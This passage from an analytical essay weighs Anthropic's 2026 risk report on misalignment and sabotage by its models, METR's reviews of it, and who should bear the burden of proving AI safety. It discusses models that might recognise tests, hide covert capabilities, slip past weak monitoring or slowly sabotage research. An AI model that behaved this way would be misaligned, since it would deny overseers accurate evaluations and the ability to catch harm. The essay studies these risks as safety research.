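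By the checklist, the finding is strongest on scope. It applies to Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026, mainly Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that the company calls Model 2, and it covers internal and external use separately. Anthropic also lists four ways the finding could be wrong. The models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly with scale, they might recognise tests more often, or misalignment that appears only in certain situations might be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

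The finding is weakest in how it bounds the risk, because Anthropic expresses its conclusions in words such as "low" and "somewhat unlikely". In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had called the risk from the company's models at the time "very low, but not fully negligible". The change from "very low" to "low" shows that Anthropic had become more worried, but readers can't tell whether it thinks the risk has doubled or risen a hundredfold. A made-up number would not be better, because nobody can sample catastrophes and a precise figure could make a judgement look like a measurement.

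The four limitations also don't give a clear test for refuting the finding. An outsider has no obvious way to show that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, or to say how much more often they would have to do so for the rating to rise from "low". A developer could make this easier by stating in advance which results would refute its finding, such as its assessment failing to catch a certain number of planted misaligned models.

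Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

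The review was closer to limited assurance than to a full audit. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

Their main reason for agreeing, that the models aren't capable enough, is itself a negative claim. In June, METR (2026) had run Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities without more hard tasks. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, because its progress looked in line with earlier trends and it made poor choices on an open-ended task. These findings are decent evidence that Mythos 5 had important weaknesses, but they don't measure the limit of its ability to sabotage research or hide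 its actions.

METR had previously agreed with Anthropic's conclusions but criticised the evidence for them. In March METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were, because the model might have recognised them and they had missed some minor misbehaviour. In May METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI that automates research in an earlier risk report. It accepted the conclusion but did not think the report adequately supported it.

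According to the full text of the March review, METR (2026) was confident partly because Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is useful evidence about failures that would show up quickly, but much weaker evidence about rare catastrophes. By the rule of three, five weeks without an event are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with an average of one every twelve days. Slow sabotage of research might also stay hidden for more than five weeks.

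The evidence supports "low" as a reasonable best estimate for the models of July 2026, but it does not establish that those models are aligned.

An estimate that relies on models having limited capabilities can quickly become outdated. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers another part of the same report, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe from automated research. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold at the time. The risk report can't establish the risk from later models such as Mythos 5.2, and each more capable model weakens the argument that Anthropic's models can't do much harm.

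### Who has to prove it

In the copyright cases, the side with the burden of proof lost when evidence was missing. If nobody can show whether a new AI model is safe, developers who have the burden of proof can't release it. If the burden is on critics instead, the release goes ahead until someone demonstrates a danger.

*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that AI developers should have to show that certain risks are below limits set by regulators. Designers of nuclear reactors in the United States already have to show that they expect damage to a reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years. The paper's illustrative limit for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons is 1 in 100,000. Developers could use evidence from a model's behaviour, internals and training, and from the company's security and emergency plans.

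Developers also have much of the evidence to themselves, including the weights, the training records and the logs. They can plant faults in copies of a model to measure how good their tests are. If critics had to prove danger, a developer could benefit from testing less and sharing less. The developer also profits from a release, while many of the people the release could harm have no say in it.

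The most serious objection is that developers might be unable to meet the burden of proof even if their model is safe. To support a limit of 1 in 100,000 on the chance of catastrophe per deployment from trials alone, a developer would need about 300,000 independent deployments without one. Nuclear engineers avoid this problem by combining measured failure rates for pumps, valves and other parts, but nobody can yet divide a language model into parts with known failure rates. A regulator who demanded such a figure might block every release or approve the company with the most confident report.

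Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' current claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, wants companies and outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence before anyone relies on formal safety claims. Other scientists could then judge the evidence and develop common standards.

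Restrictions also have drawbacks. Amer and colleagues point out that blocking permitted information can withhold a warning or remedy that someone needs, so a developer can't assume that refusing more requests makes a system safer. A strict burden of proof would be easier for a large company to meet than a small one, and could delay useful models along with dangerous ones.

These are good arguments against demanding proof that a model will never do harm, but much weaker arguments against requiring developers to complete the checklist. A developer can always state which version it tested, who searched and what the judges missed, even if the results are disappointing. It can also admit that it has no numerical bound. Critics should still have to support their own claims, and a working prompt with a record of the output is usually enough.

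A developer must still decide what to do when the evidence is too weak. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports criticism of Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility and argued that the company has more influence on the industry if it stays at the frontier. But if a company can proceed without the evidence, it doesn't really carry the burden of proof. Cotra recommends standards that apply to every company. These would reduce the competitive disadvantage of waiting, though the regulator would still have to choose how much risk to accept.
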